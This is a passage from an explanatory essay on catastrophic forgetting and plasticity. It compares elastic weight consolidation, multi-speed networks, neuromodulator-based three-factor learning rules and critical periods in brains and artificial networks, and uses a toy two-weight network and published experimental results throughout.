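Penalties accumulate as a network learns more tasks. *NORACL* (2026), which proposes letting networks grow, analyzes EWC in a network of fixed size and finds that the share of new information the network can store declines as a power of the number of tasks it has already learned.

The two-weight network shows the decline if n earlier tasks have each given w1 an importance of 1 and left it at 0.5. With λ = 1, the new item moves w1 only 1/(n + 1) of the way to 0. That is half the distance after one earlier task, a tenth after nine, and a hundredth after 99. In the last case, the new item's output is still 0.495 when it should be 0. The weight is in effect an average of the values that suit each task, so each new task changes it less.

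This helps explain why Masse and colleagues' networks, when protected only by synaptic intelligence, were much less accurate after 500 tasks than after 100.

Penalties can fail much earlier if the learner has to compare old material with new. This would explain why the two methods that slow changes to important weights did no better than no protection in the CIFAR-10 test by Buzzega and colleagues. A penalty can preserve the network's ability to tell a cat from a deer, but the network gets no practice telling a cat from a truck if the two never appear together in training.

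### Networks that learn at several speeds

Another approach, closer to the beaker model, is to let parts of a network change at different rates. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes today's language models as having only two speeds. One part adjusts to every new word but keeps nothing once the text is gone. The other stores what the model learned in training and then stops changing. The paper replaces this second part with a chain of blocks that update on different schedules. Each block collects corrections for its own set number of steps, then applies them all at once.

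The idea is that a slower block may still hold what new learning overwrites in a fast one. The slower block can then pass it back, because training links the blocks' starting states.

The team converted Llama 3 language models to this design and trained them on another 15 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models then learned new categories in stages, including 150 kinds of request to an assistant and 77 kinds of banking question. They outperformed both models using EWC and unconverted models that learned from examples in the prompt. In another test, models learned to translate Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other, from material in their context. An ordinary model's translations were much worse than when it had learned either language alone. A model with three extra levels of memory nearly closed that gap.

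The slowest level seems to matter, since performance fell when the researchers made it update more often. Removing the multi-speed memory from their full system, Hope, raised its perplexity from 12.24 to 13.04. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, not how much it forgets, so this is a modest loss in ordinary language ability.

A slow schedule cannot prevent forgetting by itself. Suppose w1 in the two-weight network updates every ten steps, using the sum of ten errors and a learning rate of 0.05. When the network trains on the new item alone, w1 halves every ten steps instead of every step, but still goes to 0. If each set of ten steps includes both items, the combined corrections lead to (0, 1), as interleaving does. A slow block should therefore help most when its schedule is long enough to cover a mixture of experience. Behrouz and colleagues do not claim to have solved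 catastrophic forgetting, which they see as a natural result of fitting experience into limited capacity.

### Measuring the importance of a rarely used value

EWC averages importance over the old data, so a weight that matters only in rare situations gets a low score, even if the stakes in those situations are high. Suppose w2 matters in one old example out of 10,000, which gives it an importance of 0.0001. If a new task pulls w2 toward 0 as hard as the new item pulled w1, w2 falls from 0.5 to about 0.00005. A penalty 10,000 times stronger would keep it at 0.25, but would also make weights that matter in every old example almost impossible to move.

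A better option is to measure importance on a separate set of high-stakes cases. The importance of w2, averaged over only those cases, would be 1 again. A developer could use requests that a language model ought to refuse. Someone still has to think of the cases, as with replay, but doesn't have to store them afterwards.

Even when importance is measured on the right cases, the model's confidence can distort the result. If a model refuses a harmful request with a probability of 0.999, the weights behind that refusal can look far less important than those behind a refusal it gives with a probability of 0.9, so its firmest refusals would get the least protection. One possible remedy is to change groups of weights by large amounts, as in the noise test on the Atari agent, and record which changes make the refusals fail, though this would take a great many tests in a large network. Synaptic intelligence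 would keep a record of the weights' importance from earlier training, but only if that training had included occasions to refuse.

The cruder, diagonal version of EWC may have an advantage here. With the diagonal penalty, the two-weight network ends at (0.25, 0.5), and its response to the untested input (0,1) stays at 0.5. With the full matrix, it ends at (0, 1), and that response doubles, as it did with replay. The full matrix preserves the old answer but lets the weights move in any way that doesn't affect it. The diagonal penalty keeps the weights near their old values, which can also protect behavior that nobody thought to test, but the network learns the new item less well. That trade-off may be worthwhile for a value whose important cases are hard to list in advance.

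Brains may not need frequent practice to identify what matters. Under the tagging and capture hypothesis, even a single experience can tag a synapse, which then keeps its change if a trigger event supplies the necessary proteins in time. A nurse who sees a concealed mistake hurt a patient could remember the lesson for life. But the proteins would be available to any synapse with a tag at that moment, including those that recorded irrelevant details such as the color of the walls.

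## Chemical signals that switch the brain between learning and protecting

The arrival of a chemical can be the trigger that lets a tagged synapse keep its change. Small groups of neurons release chemicals called neuromodulators, such as dopamine, noradrenaline, acetylcholine and serotonin, over large areas of the brain. Neuromodulators alter how other neurons respond and learn, and can make many connections at once easier or harder to change, depending on what is happening at the time.

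### Three factors for one change

A three-factor rule adds a modulatory signal to the joint activity that a Hebbian rule requires. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, describe two stages. Joint activity first leaves a temporary flag at the synapse, called an eligibility trace. The weight then changes only if the modulator arrives before the flag fades:

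flag = activity before the synapse × activity after it, fading with time

change in weight = flag × M

M is the strength of the modulatory signal. If M is 0, the weight doesn't change. A negative M weakens a connection that a positive M would have strengthened. *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules* calls M an extrinsic signal because it comes from outside the synapse and the two neurons it joins.

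At its starting weights, the two-weight network answers the new item, (1,0), with 0.5, so the flag on w1 is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The flag on w2 is 0 because its input is 0. If M is −0.5, w1 drops by 0.25, and further steps take the weights to (0, 0.5), as ordinary error correction did. If M is 0, the network keeps the old item but can't learn the new one. M, the shared signal, controls when and how fast the network learns, but the flags determine which connections change. Because w2 never gets a flag during training on the new item alone, no timing of M would lead to (0, 1).

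The flag has to last about as long as feedback takes to arrive. Gerstner and colleagues give the example of a baby who grasps a milk bottle on the third try. If the flag fades too soon, the reward can't strengthen the successful movement, and if it lasts too long, the reward also strengthens the two failed ones. Theorists therefore predicted that the flag lasts about 0.2 to 2 seconds for simple actions.

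In 2014 Yagishita and colleagues tested this in the striatum, a region involved in selecting actions. They activated both sides of a synapse for about a second and triggered dopamine release at different times. The spines grew if the dopamine arrived during the pairing or about a second later, but not if it arrived four seconds later. The windows are different in the cortex, where noradrenaline could strengthen synapses up to 5 seconds after the pairing and serotonin could weaken them up to 2.5 seconds after. These experiments support the rule at individual synapses, but they don't show how much of an animal's learning depends on it.

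### Acetylcholine and the separation of learning from recall

When a network stores and recalls memories through the same connections, recall can interfere with learning. Suppose the network has learned that A goes with B, and A now appears with C. If A makes the network recall B while it is learning about C, it will strengthen the old pairing and may also link B to C. Psychologists call this proactive interference, in which old memories get in the way of new ones.

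Michael Hasselmo proposed that acetylcholine prevents this by switching the network between two modes. According to *Modulation of Hippocampal Circuits by Muscarinic and Nicotinic Receptors*, high acetylcholine levels strengthen the effect of incoming signals and suppress the feedback connections that retrieve old memories. In the hippocampus, this favors sensory input over stored associations from CA3. *Effects of acetylcholine on neuronal properties in entorhinal cortex* adds that acetylcholine also makes the suppressed synapses easier to strengthen. They can therefore record a new pattern without reactivating the old one.

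When acetylcholine is low, the feedback connections regain their influence, which favors recall and consolidation. *A specific role for septohippocampal acetylcholine in memory?* notes that levels are low during quiet rest and slow-wave sleep (the deepest part of non-REM sleep), which is when the ripples that accompany replay occur. The switch keeps recall from distorting new learning, but it doesn't prevent new learning from overwriting old memories, because the connections are more plastic while acetylcholine is high. The old memories still need replay or some other protection.

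Animal experiments support the learning half of the account. *The Cholinergic System Modulates Memory and Hippocampal Plasticity* describes rats with damaged acetylcholine systems that had to find a platform in a pool of water. They did about as well as healthy rats except when the platform moved every day and the previous day's location could interfere. *Internal Cholinergic Regulation of Learning and Recall* cites experiments in which learning about odors depended on working acetylcholine receptors, especially when the situation was ambiguous.

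*The EEG as an index of neuromodulator balance* describes a study of memory consolidation in which Gais and Born gave sleeping people physostigmine, a drug that raises acetylcholine. The drug completely blocked the benefit of slow-wave sleep for remembering word pairs, but not for a mirror-tracing skill. In another study, drugs that blocked acetylcholine receptors half an hour after learning improved the consolidation of word pairs. *Impaired spatial learning and suppression of sharp wave ripples by cholinergic activation* also found that activating acetylcholine neurons when animals were at their goal suppressed ripples and impaired learning of the goal's location.

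The results of *Odor cueing during slow-wave sleep benefits memory independently of low cholinergic tone* (Klinzing, Kugler and colleagues, 2017) do not fit so well. Twenty-nine men learned the positions of 15 pairs of cards while smelling an odor, then slept for about 40 minutes. About half received physostigmine while they slept, and the others a placebo. Each man slept in the laboratory twice, once with the odor during slow-wave sleep and once without it. After waking, the men learned new positions for the same cards, then tried to recall the original ones. The table shows their recall as a percentage of what they knew before sleep.

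| Infusion during sleep | Odor | No odor |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 63.7% | 49.0% |
| Physostigmine | 63.7% | 54.9% |

The odor improved memory overall, and there was no significant evidence that the drug changed this benefit (p = 0.56). But the study was small, and the benefit was not significant in the physostigmine group alone, so the drug may still have weakened it. On the no-odor nights, the men who received the drug remembered slightly more than the placebo group, though they should have remembered less if high acetylcholine blocks consolidation. Perhaps the effect depends on the task, since the earlier study used word pairs.

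Lesion studies also suggest a narrower role for acetylcholine than the drug studies do. Destroying only the acetylcholine neurons that supply the hippocampus has relatively little effect on learning and memory. Acetylcholine may matter mainly when a familiar cue takes on a new meaning, as happened with the rats whose platform kept moving.

### Dopamine and what the brain keeps

Acetylcholine sometimes weakens active synapses instead of strengthening them. *Acetylcholine-modulated plasticity in reward-driven navigation* builds on experiments in the hippocampus in which acetylcholine weakened synapses regardless of which neuron fired first, and dopamine could strengthen them after a delay. Gerstner and colleagues report that dopamine still had this effect a minute later, but not after 30 minutes. An animal could therefore explore a route without memorizing it, then memorize it if it led to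 food.

Dopamine can also affect whether a change lasts. Gerstner and colleagues describe neuromodulators such as dopamine as the trigger in synaptic tagging and capture, in which the tag fades over about an hour. An ordinary event could therefore leave a lasting memory if something important happened within about an hour.

In theories of learning from reward, the third factor is

M = reward received − reward expected

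Short bursts of dopamine behave much like this difference. If a reward is fully expected, M is 0 and the connections don't change, which protects a reliable habit without any measure of its importance. If the reward fails to arrive, M is negative and can weaken the habit. A value that a person learned through praise could weaken in the same way once the praise stops, unless something else supports it by then.

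### Noradrenaline and unexpected change

In 2005 Angela Yu and Peter Dayan proposed that two neuromodulators signal different kinds of uncertainty. In their account, acetylcholine signals expected uncertainty, the known unreliability of a familiar situation, such as a bus route where delays are common. Noradrenaline signals unexpected uncertainty, when the situation itself may have changed, as when a bus that is always punctual fails to appear. *Separable actions of acetylcholine and noradrenaline on neuronal ensemble formation* suggests that expected uncertainty calls for adapting existing groups of neurons and unexpected uncertainty for forming new ones. ART similarly opens a new category when an input fails the vigilance test.

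A learner can move its belief a fraction K of the way toward each new piece of evidence, as the running estimate of flying birds did. A standard formula, the Kalman filter, calculates K from the learner's uncertainty:

K = P / (P + R)

P is the learner's uncertainty about its current belief, and R is the noise in the evidence, both measured as variances. If P and R are both 1, K is 0.5 and the belief moves halfway to the evidence. If P is 0.01 and R is still 1, K is about 0.01 and the belief moves only about 1% of the way. If P is 0, K is 0 and the belief doesn't change, whatever the evidence.

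Each observation reduces P to (1 − K) × P. Starting from P = 1, the learning rate falls from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4, and after 99 observations P is 0.01. A learner that assumes the world never changes will therefore slowly become rigid. If it allows for change by adding a small amount Q to P before each observation, K settles at a level above zero:

| Expected change between observations (Q) | Long-run learning rate K, with R = 1 |
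|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.62 |

When the environment changes abruptly, P should rise sharply. Raising it from 0.01 to 1 makes the next piece of evidence count about fifty times as much. In Yu and Dayan's proposal, noradrenaline would trigger this rise. Acetylcholine is harder to place in the formula. If it signals known noise, it should raise R and slow learning, but in Hasselmo's account it promotes learning.

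The Kalman filter can also solve the two-weight problem without replay. Learning the old item exactly fixes w1 + w2 at 1 but leaves the split between the two weights uncertain, so evidence that w1 is too high is also evidence that w2 is too low. If the new item's target contains no noise, one update moves the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1). Like the full Fisher matrix, this method needs an entry for every pair of weights, which a single chemical signal could not supply. It also leaves P at 0 for the old answer, so if that answer was wrong, no later correction of the old item could change it.

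People adjust their learning rates too. *Making predictions in a changing world* reports that people learn faster when their environment changes often, and that activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, near the front of the brain, rises with their learning rate. The paper suggests this activity may have more to do with discarding old beliefs, which raises P, than with learning new ones.

*Pharmacological Fingerprints of Contextual Uncertainty* tested the role of these chemicals by blocking receptors for noradrenaline, acetylcholine or dopamine in 128 volunteers. The volunteers had to respond quickly to events whose probabilities sometimes changed, and the researchers used a learning model to estimate how each person handled uncertainty. The researchers concluded that noradrenaline influences learning after unexpected changes, which fits Yu and Dayan's proposal. Acetylcholine seemed to affect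 whether people attributed a surprise to chance or to a change of context, and dopamine seemed to affect how they used their estimates of uncertainty. These conclusions depend on the learning model, and the task involved beliefs about what would happen next, not values.

The evidence from brain imaging is less clear. *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* describes a study in which unexpected uncertainty was associated with lower sustained activity in what may have been the locus coeruleus, a brainstem source of noradrenaline that is hard to identify in ordinary scans. This need not contradict the theory, because lower sustained activity can accompany stronger brief bursts.

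### Artificial networks that control their own learning

Engineers can train a network to produce its own modulatory signal. In *Backpropamine* (Miconi, Rawal and colleagues, 2020), one output of the network sets M for its changeable connections. The network learned when to raise or lower M by training over many short episodes. In one task, it had to use rewards and penalties to discover which of four cues was the target. Networks with the learned signal succeeded, while networks whose connections changed without it failed. But the changeable part of each connection reset to zero at the start of each episode, so the test did not measure long-term forgetting.

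Beaulieu, Frati and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Continually Learn*, tested forgetting more directly with a method called ANML. A gating network turns down units in a second network depending on the input, which also limits how much that second network's connections change. Unlike the gates that Masse and colleagues used, the gating network doesn't need a signal identifying the task. The researchers first trained both networks on practice sequences that rewarded learning without forgetting. They then froze the gating network and trained the second network on 600 new classes of handwritten characters, one after another.

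After learning the classes in sequence, ANML correctly identified 63.8% of new examples, compared with 18.2% for the previous best method and 44.2% for a variant that adjusted only its final layer. With the classes mixed together, ANML reached 71%, so sequential learning lowered its accuracy by only about seven percentage points. Its gates left 5.9% of units active on average. The previous best method left only 3.9% active but forgot more, so sparse activity alone doesn't explain the result.

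Levine, van Dijk and Kay (2026) used a three-factor rule in *AutoHebb*. A control network receives the main network's internal activity and a signal for right or wrong, then produces M. They tested whether the system could learn to rank items and to sort other items into groups, one task after the other. It had to answer questions about combinations it had not seen in training, with no signal identifying the task. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

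| Method | Ranking (learned first) | Grouping (learned second) | Grouping (learned first) | Ranking (learned second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoHebb, two modulators | 87.7% | 77.2% | 77.7% | 88.8% |
| AutoHebb, one modulator | 70.0% | 56.7% | 54.8% | 63.7% |
| ANML | 63.0% | 70.0% | 69.3% | 61.7% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 50.7% | 49.9% | 50.1% | 49.4% |

AutoHebb and ANML had been trained on many sequences of these two kinds of task, but elastic weight consolidation had not, so its score is a poor measure of how well it could do with similar training. In a separate test, the researchers repeatedly showed AutoHebb networks the same pair of items, which resembled the focused learning that damaged the penguin network. The AutoHebb networks gradually lowered M, and their later answers deteriorated less than ANML's.

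A learned gate can also help with loss of plasticity. In *NeuMoSync*, Razavi Rohani, Khajavi and colleagues (2026) combined a network's current weights with a slowly changing average of its past weights, and trained a controller to set the mixture for each neuron. On a long series of tasks that required memorizing random labels for photographs, the system averaged 64.7% accuracy, compared with 38.2% for the best method designed to preserve plasticity and 14.3% for ANML. But ANML did slightly better on two tests that introduced new classes of photographs. Razavi Rohani and colleagues don't present their system as a complete remedy for forgetting, and they combined it with a replay buffer to get competitive retention.

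### Who controls the gate

If surprise or reward switches learning on, anyone who controls the surprise or reward can switch it on too. In AutoHebb, M depends partly on external right-or-wrong feedback, so someone who supplied false feedback could influence both what the network learned and when. The control network also receives the main network's internal activity, so training might teach it to discount suspicious feedback, but the feedback in these experiments was always accurate.

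A person could be exposed in a similar way. Suppose a nurse starts work at a new hospital, where much is unfamiliar and she has good reason to learn quickly. A supervisor unexpectedly praises her for leaving a mistake out of a report. Under the three-factor rule, the praise could strengthen the connections that had just been active, making her more likely to hide the next mistake, even though nobody has given her a reason to think it right. The experiments on synapses and reaction times do not test this prediction.

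Prediction error is an unreliable guide even for beliefs about facts. *Acetylcholine modulates prefrontal outcome coding during threat learning under uncertainty* points out that a large error may mean that the environment has changed and learning should speed up, or that the outcome was a chance event to ignore. Values raise a further problem, because a surprise can reveal a real and lasting change in the world and still be no reason to change a value. If the nurse discovers that most of her colleagues hide their mistakes, she should quickly revise her beliefs about them, but the discovery doesn't show that she should hide her own mistakes. Neuromodulators spread widely, however, so the signal that helps her learn about her colleagues could also change connections that support her honesty, if those connections are flagged at the time.

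The Kalman filter has this problem too, because it assumes that the evidence is a noisy measurement of whatever the belief is about. A learner that treated other people's behavior as a measurement of how honest it ought to be would gradually adopt their standards. Setting P to 0 would prevent this, but would also stop the learner from changing for good reasons. A small P offers only partial protection. With P = 0.01, R = 1 and no allowance for change over time, one misleading example moves the belief about 1% of the way toward that example, and a hundred consistent ones move it halfway.

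## Periods of high plasticity that close, and how they reopen

Neuromodulators can make a circuit easier or harder to change from one moment to the next. Some circuits also go through one long period of high plasticity early in life, called a critical period, and then become much harder to change. Experience during a critical period has lasting effects on how the brain works, while the same experience later has little effect. Finches learn their songs in a critical period, but the best-understood example is vision.

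### How one eye loses its place in the cortex

Many neurons in the primary visual cortex, where signals from the two eyes first come together, respond to both eyes but prefer one, a preference known as ocular dominance. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel closed one eye of a kitten from the age of one week until two and a half months, then found no neurons in this area that responded to that eye. The retina and the relay between eye and cortex still worked normally. Closing an adult cat's eye for much longer barely changed which eye its neurons preferred.

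Children can develop a similar condition, amblyopia or "lazy eye", if a squint or an uncorrected difference between the eyes spoils the input from one of them. Doctors usually cover the good eye to force the child to use the weak one. This treatment works less well as the child gets older.

The eyes compete for the same neurons, and competition alone can make early damage last. Suppose the two inputs of the two-weight network are two eyes, both weights start at 0, and the network has to output 1 whenever it sees an object. Training each stage to completion gives these weights:

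| Experience | w1 (first eye) | w2 (second eye) |
|---|---|---|
| Both eyes open throughout | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second eye closed at first, then both open | 1 | 0 |
| Both open at first, second eye closed for a while, then both open | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Second eye closed at first, then first eye covered, then both open | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the second eye is closed at first, the first eye learns to produce the correct output alone. When the second eye opens, there is no error to learn from, so its weight, w2, never grows. Covering the first eye produces an error again, and the second eye recovers. The same closure does less harm after both eyes have learned. The learning rate is the same throughout, so a lasting deficit does not prove that connections have become rigid. But late closure still changes the weights in this network, so competition alone can't explain why closing an adult cat's eye has so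 little effect. The adult cortex must also be harder to change.

### What opens and closes the period

The critical period for vision opens when parvalbumin cells mature. These inhibitory neurons control how strongly neighboring neurons respond. *Regulation of the E/I-balance by the neural matrisome* describes mice with a disrupted gene for making GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. Closing one eye did not shift their ocular dominance until researchers gave them benzodiazepines, drugs that strengthen the effect of GABA. *Glial regulation of critical period plasticity* reports that the same drugs can open the period early in normal animals. *Treatment of amblyopia in the adult* concludes that animals of the same age can be before, at or past peak plasticity, depending on how researchers have altered their inhibition.

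Several mechanisms close the period. Large molecules between the cells condense into perineuronal nets, mesh-like coats that form mainly around parvalbumin cells and hinder the growth of new connections. *Regulating Critical Period Plasticity* lists other "brakes", including Lynx1, a protein that binds to acetylcholine receptors, and signals from myelin, the insulation around nerve fibers. Removing these brakes can restore ocular dominance plasticity in adult rodents, so their brains evidently keep much of the machinery for change but suppress it.

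Closure also depends on experience. *Reactivation of ocular dominance plasticity in the adult visual cortex* (2002) reports that raising animals in the dark delays the formation of the nets. Dark rearing also prolongs the critical period.

### Reopening the visual cortex in animals

The 2002 experiment dissolved the nets in adult rats with chondroitinase, a bacterial enzyme. Closing one eye then shifted ocular dominance, as it normally does only in young animals. Pizzorusso and Berardi (2006), in *Structural and functional recovery from early monocular deprivation in adult rats*, tested whether the enzyme could help repair old damage. They treated adult rats that had grown up with one eye closed, and covered the good eye. The rats' ocular dominance and sharpness of vision returned completely to normal.

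The treatment worked much less well in cats, whose visual cortex is more like ours. *Effects of Digesting Chondroitin Sulfate Proteoglycans on Plasticity* (Vorobyov, Kwok and colleagues, 2013) describes cats that had one eye closed from about three weeks of age to at least three months. The team then reopened the eye and injected the enzyme into one side of the visual cortex. The enzyme cut the number of cells with a main component of the nets by 85%. In seven cats injected on the side opposite the deprived eye, the area of cortex responding to that eye grew from 13% to 41% in two weeks. In five cats injected on the same side as the eye, the area did not grow.

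Even the larger area was of little use for seeing. Its response to the deprived eye didn't vary with the orientation of the lines on the screen, and patterns shown to that eye produced almost no electrical response. The cats also had far more to recover than the rats, because closing an eye leaves a cat practically blind in that eye but reduces the finest detail a rat can see by about a third. Vorobyov and colleagues suggest that other brakes may have to be lifted as well, and they can't rule out that a longer treatment would have done more.

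Fluoxetine, an antidepressant sold as Prozac, can restore plasticity in the visual cortex of adult rats without an injection into the brain. *The antidepressant fluoxetine restores plasticity in the adult visual cortex* (Maya Vetencourt, Sale and colleagues, 2008) reported that long-term treatment restored ocular dominance plasticity and helped vision recover. The drug reduced inhibition in the cortex, and its effect on plasticity disappeared when the researchers put diazepam there. Diazepam is a benzodiazepine, a kind of drug that can open the period of high plasticity in young animals but can keep it closed in adults. Apparently a circuit needs enough inhibition to enter this period, but inhibition has to fall for the period to reopen in adulthood.

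Fluoxetine doesn't improve vision by itself. Eero Castrén, one of the researchers, stresses in a Jagiellonian University account that the rats' weak eye improved only when they also wore an eye patch. Similarly, a higher learning rate in the two-weight network would not help the second eye while the first is open, because there is no error to learn from.

Researchers can also restore plasticity in the visual cortex by changing what an animal sees. *Light reintroduction after dark exposure reactivates plasticity in adults* describes rodents that regained ocular dominance plasticity after time in darkness, including mice about a year and a half old. Fong, Duffy and colleagues (2021), in *Correction of amblyopia in cats and mice after the critical period*, obtained recovery by temporarily silencing the good eye. The result in cats matters because the enzyme had largely failed in that species.

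### Two drugs tested in people

Fluoxetine has had mixed results in people. Huttunen, Palva and colleagues (2018), in *Fluoxetine does not enhance the effect of perceptual learning on visual function*, gave 42 adults with amblyopia fluoxetine or a placebo for ten weeks. Everyone also wore an eye patch and played training games for about three and a half hours a week. Vision in the weak eye improved by 0.167 units with fluoxetine and 0.194 with the placebo, on a scale where one line of an eye chart is 0.1. The confidence interval for the difference excludes an advantage for fluoxetine of more than about half a line.

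*Treatment strategies for amblyopia in adults* describes two trials that found a benefit. In one, adults who took fluoxetine for three months while patching the good eye improved by 0.20, compared with 0.08 for those on a placebo. That difference of more than one line is outside the range consistent with Huttunen's trial. Perhaps the training games in that trial had already produced most of the improvement a drug could add, but testing this would require a trial that varies both the drug and the training.

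Both of Huttunen's groups gained almost two lines on the eye chart, and the gains largely lasted for the three months after treatment. This suggests that an adult's visual system can change more than doctors once thought. However, the trial had no untreated group, and 41 of the 42 participants needed new glasses before it began, so the glasses may account for part of the improvement.

The evidence for valproate, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, is weaker. The drug inhibits an enzyme that helps to close critical periods in mice. *Valproate reopens critical-period learning of absolute pitch* (Gervain, Vines and colleagues, 2013) tested whether it could help adults learn to name a note without hearing a reference note. Most people who have this ability, called absolute pitch, began musical training before the age of six.

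Twenty-four young men with little or no musical training took valproate or a placebo for two weeks. In the second week, they spent about ten minutes a day watching videos that paired six notes with first names such as Sarah and David. They then heard 18 piano tones and had to give the name paired with each note. Guessing would give three correct answers on average. The valproate group averaged 5.09 and the placebo group 3.50, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02).

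After a break, 18 of the men switched treatments and learned new names for six other notes. Both groups scored at chance, with 2.75 on valproate and 3.33 on the placebo. Gervain and colleagues suggest that the first set of names interfered with the second. That is plausible for the men who took valproate first, but those who took it second had learned little or nothing in the first round. They had fewer old names to confuse with the new ones, and the drug still did not help them. The trial was also less blind than intended, because 17 of the 18 correctly guessed when they had taken valproate, mostly from side effects.

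The better group in the valproate study got 28% of the notes right, which is within the 10 to 40% range for people without absolute pitch and well short of the 70 to 99% for people who have it. *Absolute pitch can be learned by some adults* raises the same objection and reports that some adults reached that level through intensive training without a drug. Wong, Cheung and colleagues (2025) provide further evidence of adult learning in *Learning fast and accurate absolute pitch judgment in adulthood*. If adults can learn absolute pitch, the critical period that valproate was supposed to reopen may not fully close.

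### Social learning in mice

Experiments on social reward learning in mice are the most relevant to values, because they concern what an animal comes to prefer. In 2019 a team led by Gül Dölen at Johns Hopkins University reported that mice learn from social rewards most readily in adolescence, and that the drug MDMA restores this learning in adults. *The Psychedelic Future of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Treatment* notes that MDMA had this effect only if the mice were with other mice when they received it.

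Nardou, Sawyer and colleagues (2023), in *Psychedelics reopen the social reward learning critical period*, extended this to other psychedelics. Each mouse spent 24 hours with its cage mates on one kind of bedding, then 24 hours alone on another. The researchers measured how long it chose to spend on each kind before and after. Adolescent mice come to prefer the bedding they associate with company, but adults normally don't. Adult males given one dose of a psychedelic two days before the test developed the preference (in groups of 9 to 18 mice), while those injected with salt water did not.

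The team tested other mice after longer delays. The longer a drug's effects last in people, the longer it kept the period open in mice:

| Drug | Effects in people | Learning still restored in mice after | No longer restored after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketamine | 0.5–2 hours | 2 days | 1 week |
| Psilocybin | 3–6 hours | 2 weeks | 3 weeks |
| MDMA | 3–6 hours | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| LSD | 8–10 hours | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
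| Ibogaine | 36–72 hours | 4 weeks | not found |

These drugs act on different receptors, so Nardou and colleagues looked for a shared effect downstream of them. They found 65 genes whose activity differed between mice in the open and closed states. Many of these genes affect the extracellular matrix, the material between cells that includes perineuronal nets. The drugs did not measurably change the synapses' baseline activity, but they made connections in a reward region easier to change by restoring the ability of oxytocin, a hormone involved in social behavior, to weaken them.

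The reopening was also selective. Psychedelics did not alter how strongly the mice learned to seek cocaine, and cocaine did not restore social learning. But the "open" and "closed" states are less distinct than they sound, because the age curve that defines them explains only 11% of the variation among mice.

Nardou and colleagues speculate that psychedelics could be a "master key" for many critical periods. *Critical Period Plasticity as a Framework for Psychedelic-Assisted Psychotherapy* applies the idea to patients, with the drug opening the brain to change and the therapist guiding that change. However, its evidence for a social critical period comes from the mouse experiments. A patient's recovery would not confirm the theory, since adults can also change in therapy without these drugs.

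### Is there a critical period for values?

None of these experiments measured a value. A mouse that prefers one bedding after spending a day on it in company has learned to associate that bedding with company, which is much narrower than a value.

Cases of deprivation show that early experience can be decisive for some abilities, including vision and language. In one well-known case, a girl grew up with almost no language until she was 13 and never learned more than the rudiments, despite intensive training. Her parents had also mistreated her in other ways, so the cause is not certain. Hardly any comparable cases exist for values, because nearly every child grows up among people who praise, blame and set an example.

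Different circuits have critical periods at different ages, so we can't infer the timing for one ability from the timing for another. *An Extracellular Perspective on CNS Maturation* includes emotional traits among the human functions that have critical periods, and suggests that higher functions may depend on the timing of lower ones. So there could be an early critical period for traits that values build on, such as how rewarding a person finds company or how easily their fear fades. Even then, the person's values could still change later, just as adults keep learning words and changing their opinions about how to use them, although they learned the sounds and grammar of their language as children.

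To test for a critical period in values, researchers would have to compare the same experience at different ages and show that later experience could not undo the difference. They would also have to rule out competition, in which an established habit keeps an alternative from developing. A child who learns to avoid blame by hiding mistakes may never practice admitting them, so the habit could last without any loss of plasticity, just as one eye can stay weak because the other dominates.

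### Early damage in artificial networks

Early training can have lasting effects on artificial networks too, even though they have no parvalbumin cells or perineuronal nets. Achille and colleagues showed this in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017; final version 2019) by training an image classifier on blurred pictures, to simulate cataracts, and then switching to sharp ones. If the switch came too late, the network never reached normal accuracy, however long it trained afterwards. Blurring did the most damage early in training, when a network trained on sharp pictures improves fastest.

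The team suggested that the loss of physical connections in developing brains might result from how information spreads through the network early in learning, rather than cause the critical period to close. A follow-up, *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023), studied linear networks, where learning is easier to analyze because each unit only adds up its weighted inputs. These networks still had critical periods when two pathways, like two eyes, competed. The effect depended on the structure of the data and was stronger in deeper networks.

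Depth matters because a deep pathway multiplies its weights together. If a pathway has two weights, a and b, its strength is a·b, and each correction to a is proportional to b. When both are 0.01, corrections are a hundredth as large as when both are 1. A pathway that falls behind early therefore also learns more slowly. This effect can't occur in the two-weight network, where each eye has only one weight.

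These findings show that training a network on bad material first and correcting it later may give a worse result than starting with good material. But we can't conclude from them that biological critical periods are only a matter of competition, because enzymes and drugs that act on the brakes on plasticity change the outcome in animals.

### When long training makes a network rigid

In the experiments on blurred images, early training prevented a network from doing one task well. A network can also lose its general ability to learn. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated this loss of plasticity by training networks on long sequences of tasks made from handwritten digits and photographs. The loss occurred in a wide range of network designs and training methods.

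One cause is easy to reproduce in the two-weight network. Suppose its output is 0 whenever its total input is negative, as with the units in many networks. If the learning rate is set too high, at 3, the first step on the new item, (1,0) with target 0, overshoots and moves w1 from 0.5 to −1. The total inputs are now −1 for the new item and −0.5 for the old one, so both outputs are 0. A small change in the weights would leave both outputs at 0, so the slope is zero and error correction no longer changes the weights. The network has forgotten the old item and can't relearn it from either example. With a linear output, the slope would not be zero, so the network could still recover if the learning rate were lowered.

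This agrees with *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024), which gives theoretical and experimental evidence that deep linear networks do not lose plasticity. Linear networks can represent only simple relationships, so the paper aims for enough nonlinearity to learn complex ones and enough linearity to keep learning.

Silent units are only part of the explanation for the loss of plasticity. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) also cites explanations based on the curvature of the error, which is how the error's slope changes as the weights change. Researchers have not settled on one cause, and fixing one may leave the others in place.

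Dohare and colleagues found that L2 regularization, which continually pulls weights toward zero, substantially reduced the problem, especially when combined with small random changes to the weights. But shrinking the weights also reduces stability. If each step shrinks both weights of the two-weight network by 1% and the old item never comes up, the network's answer to that item falls from 1 to 0.5 in 69 steps, even without any new learning.

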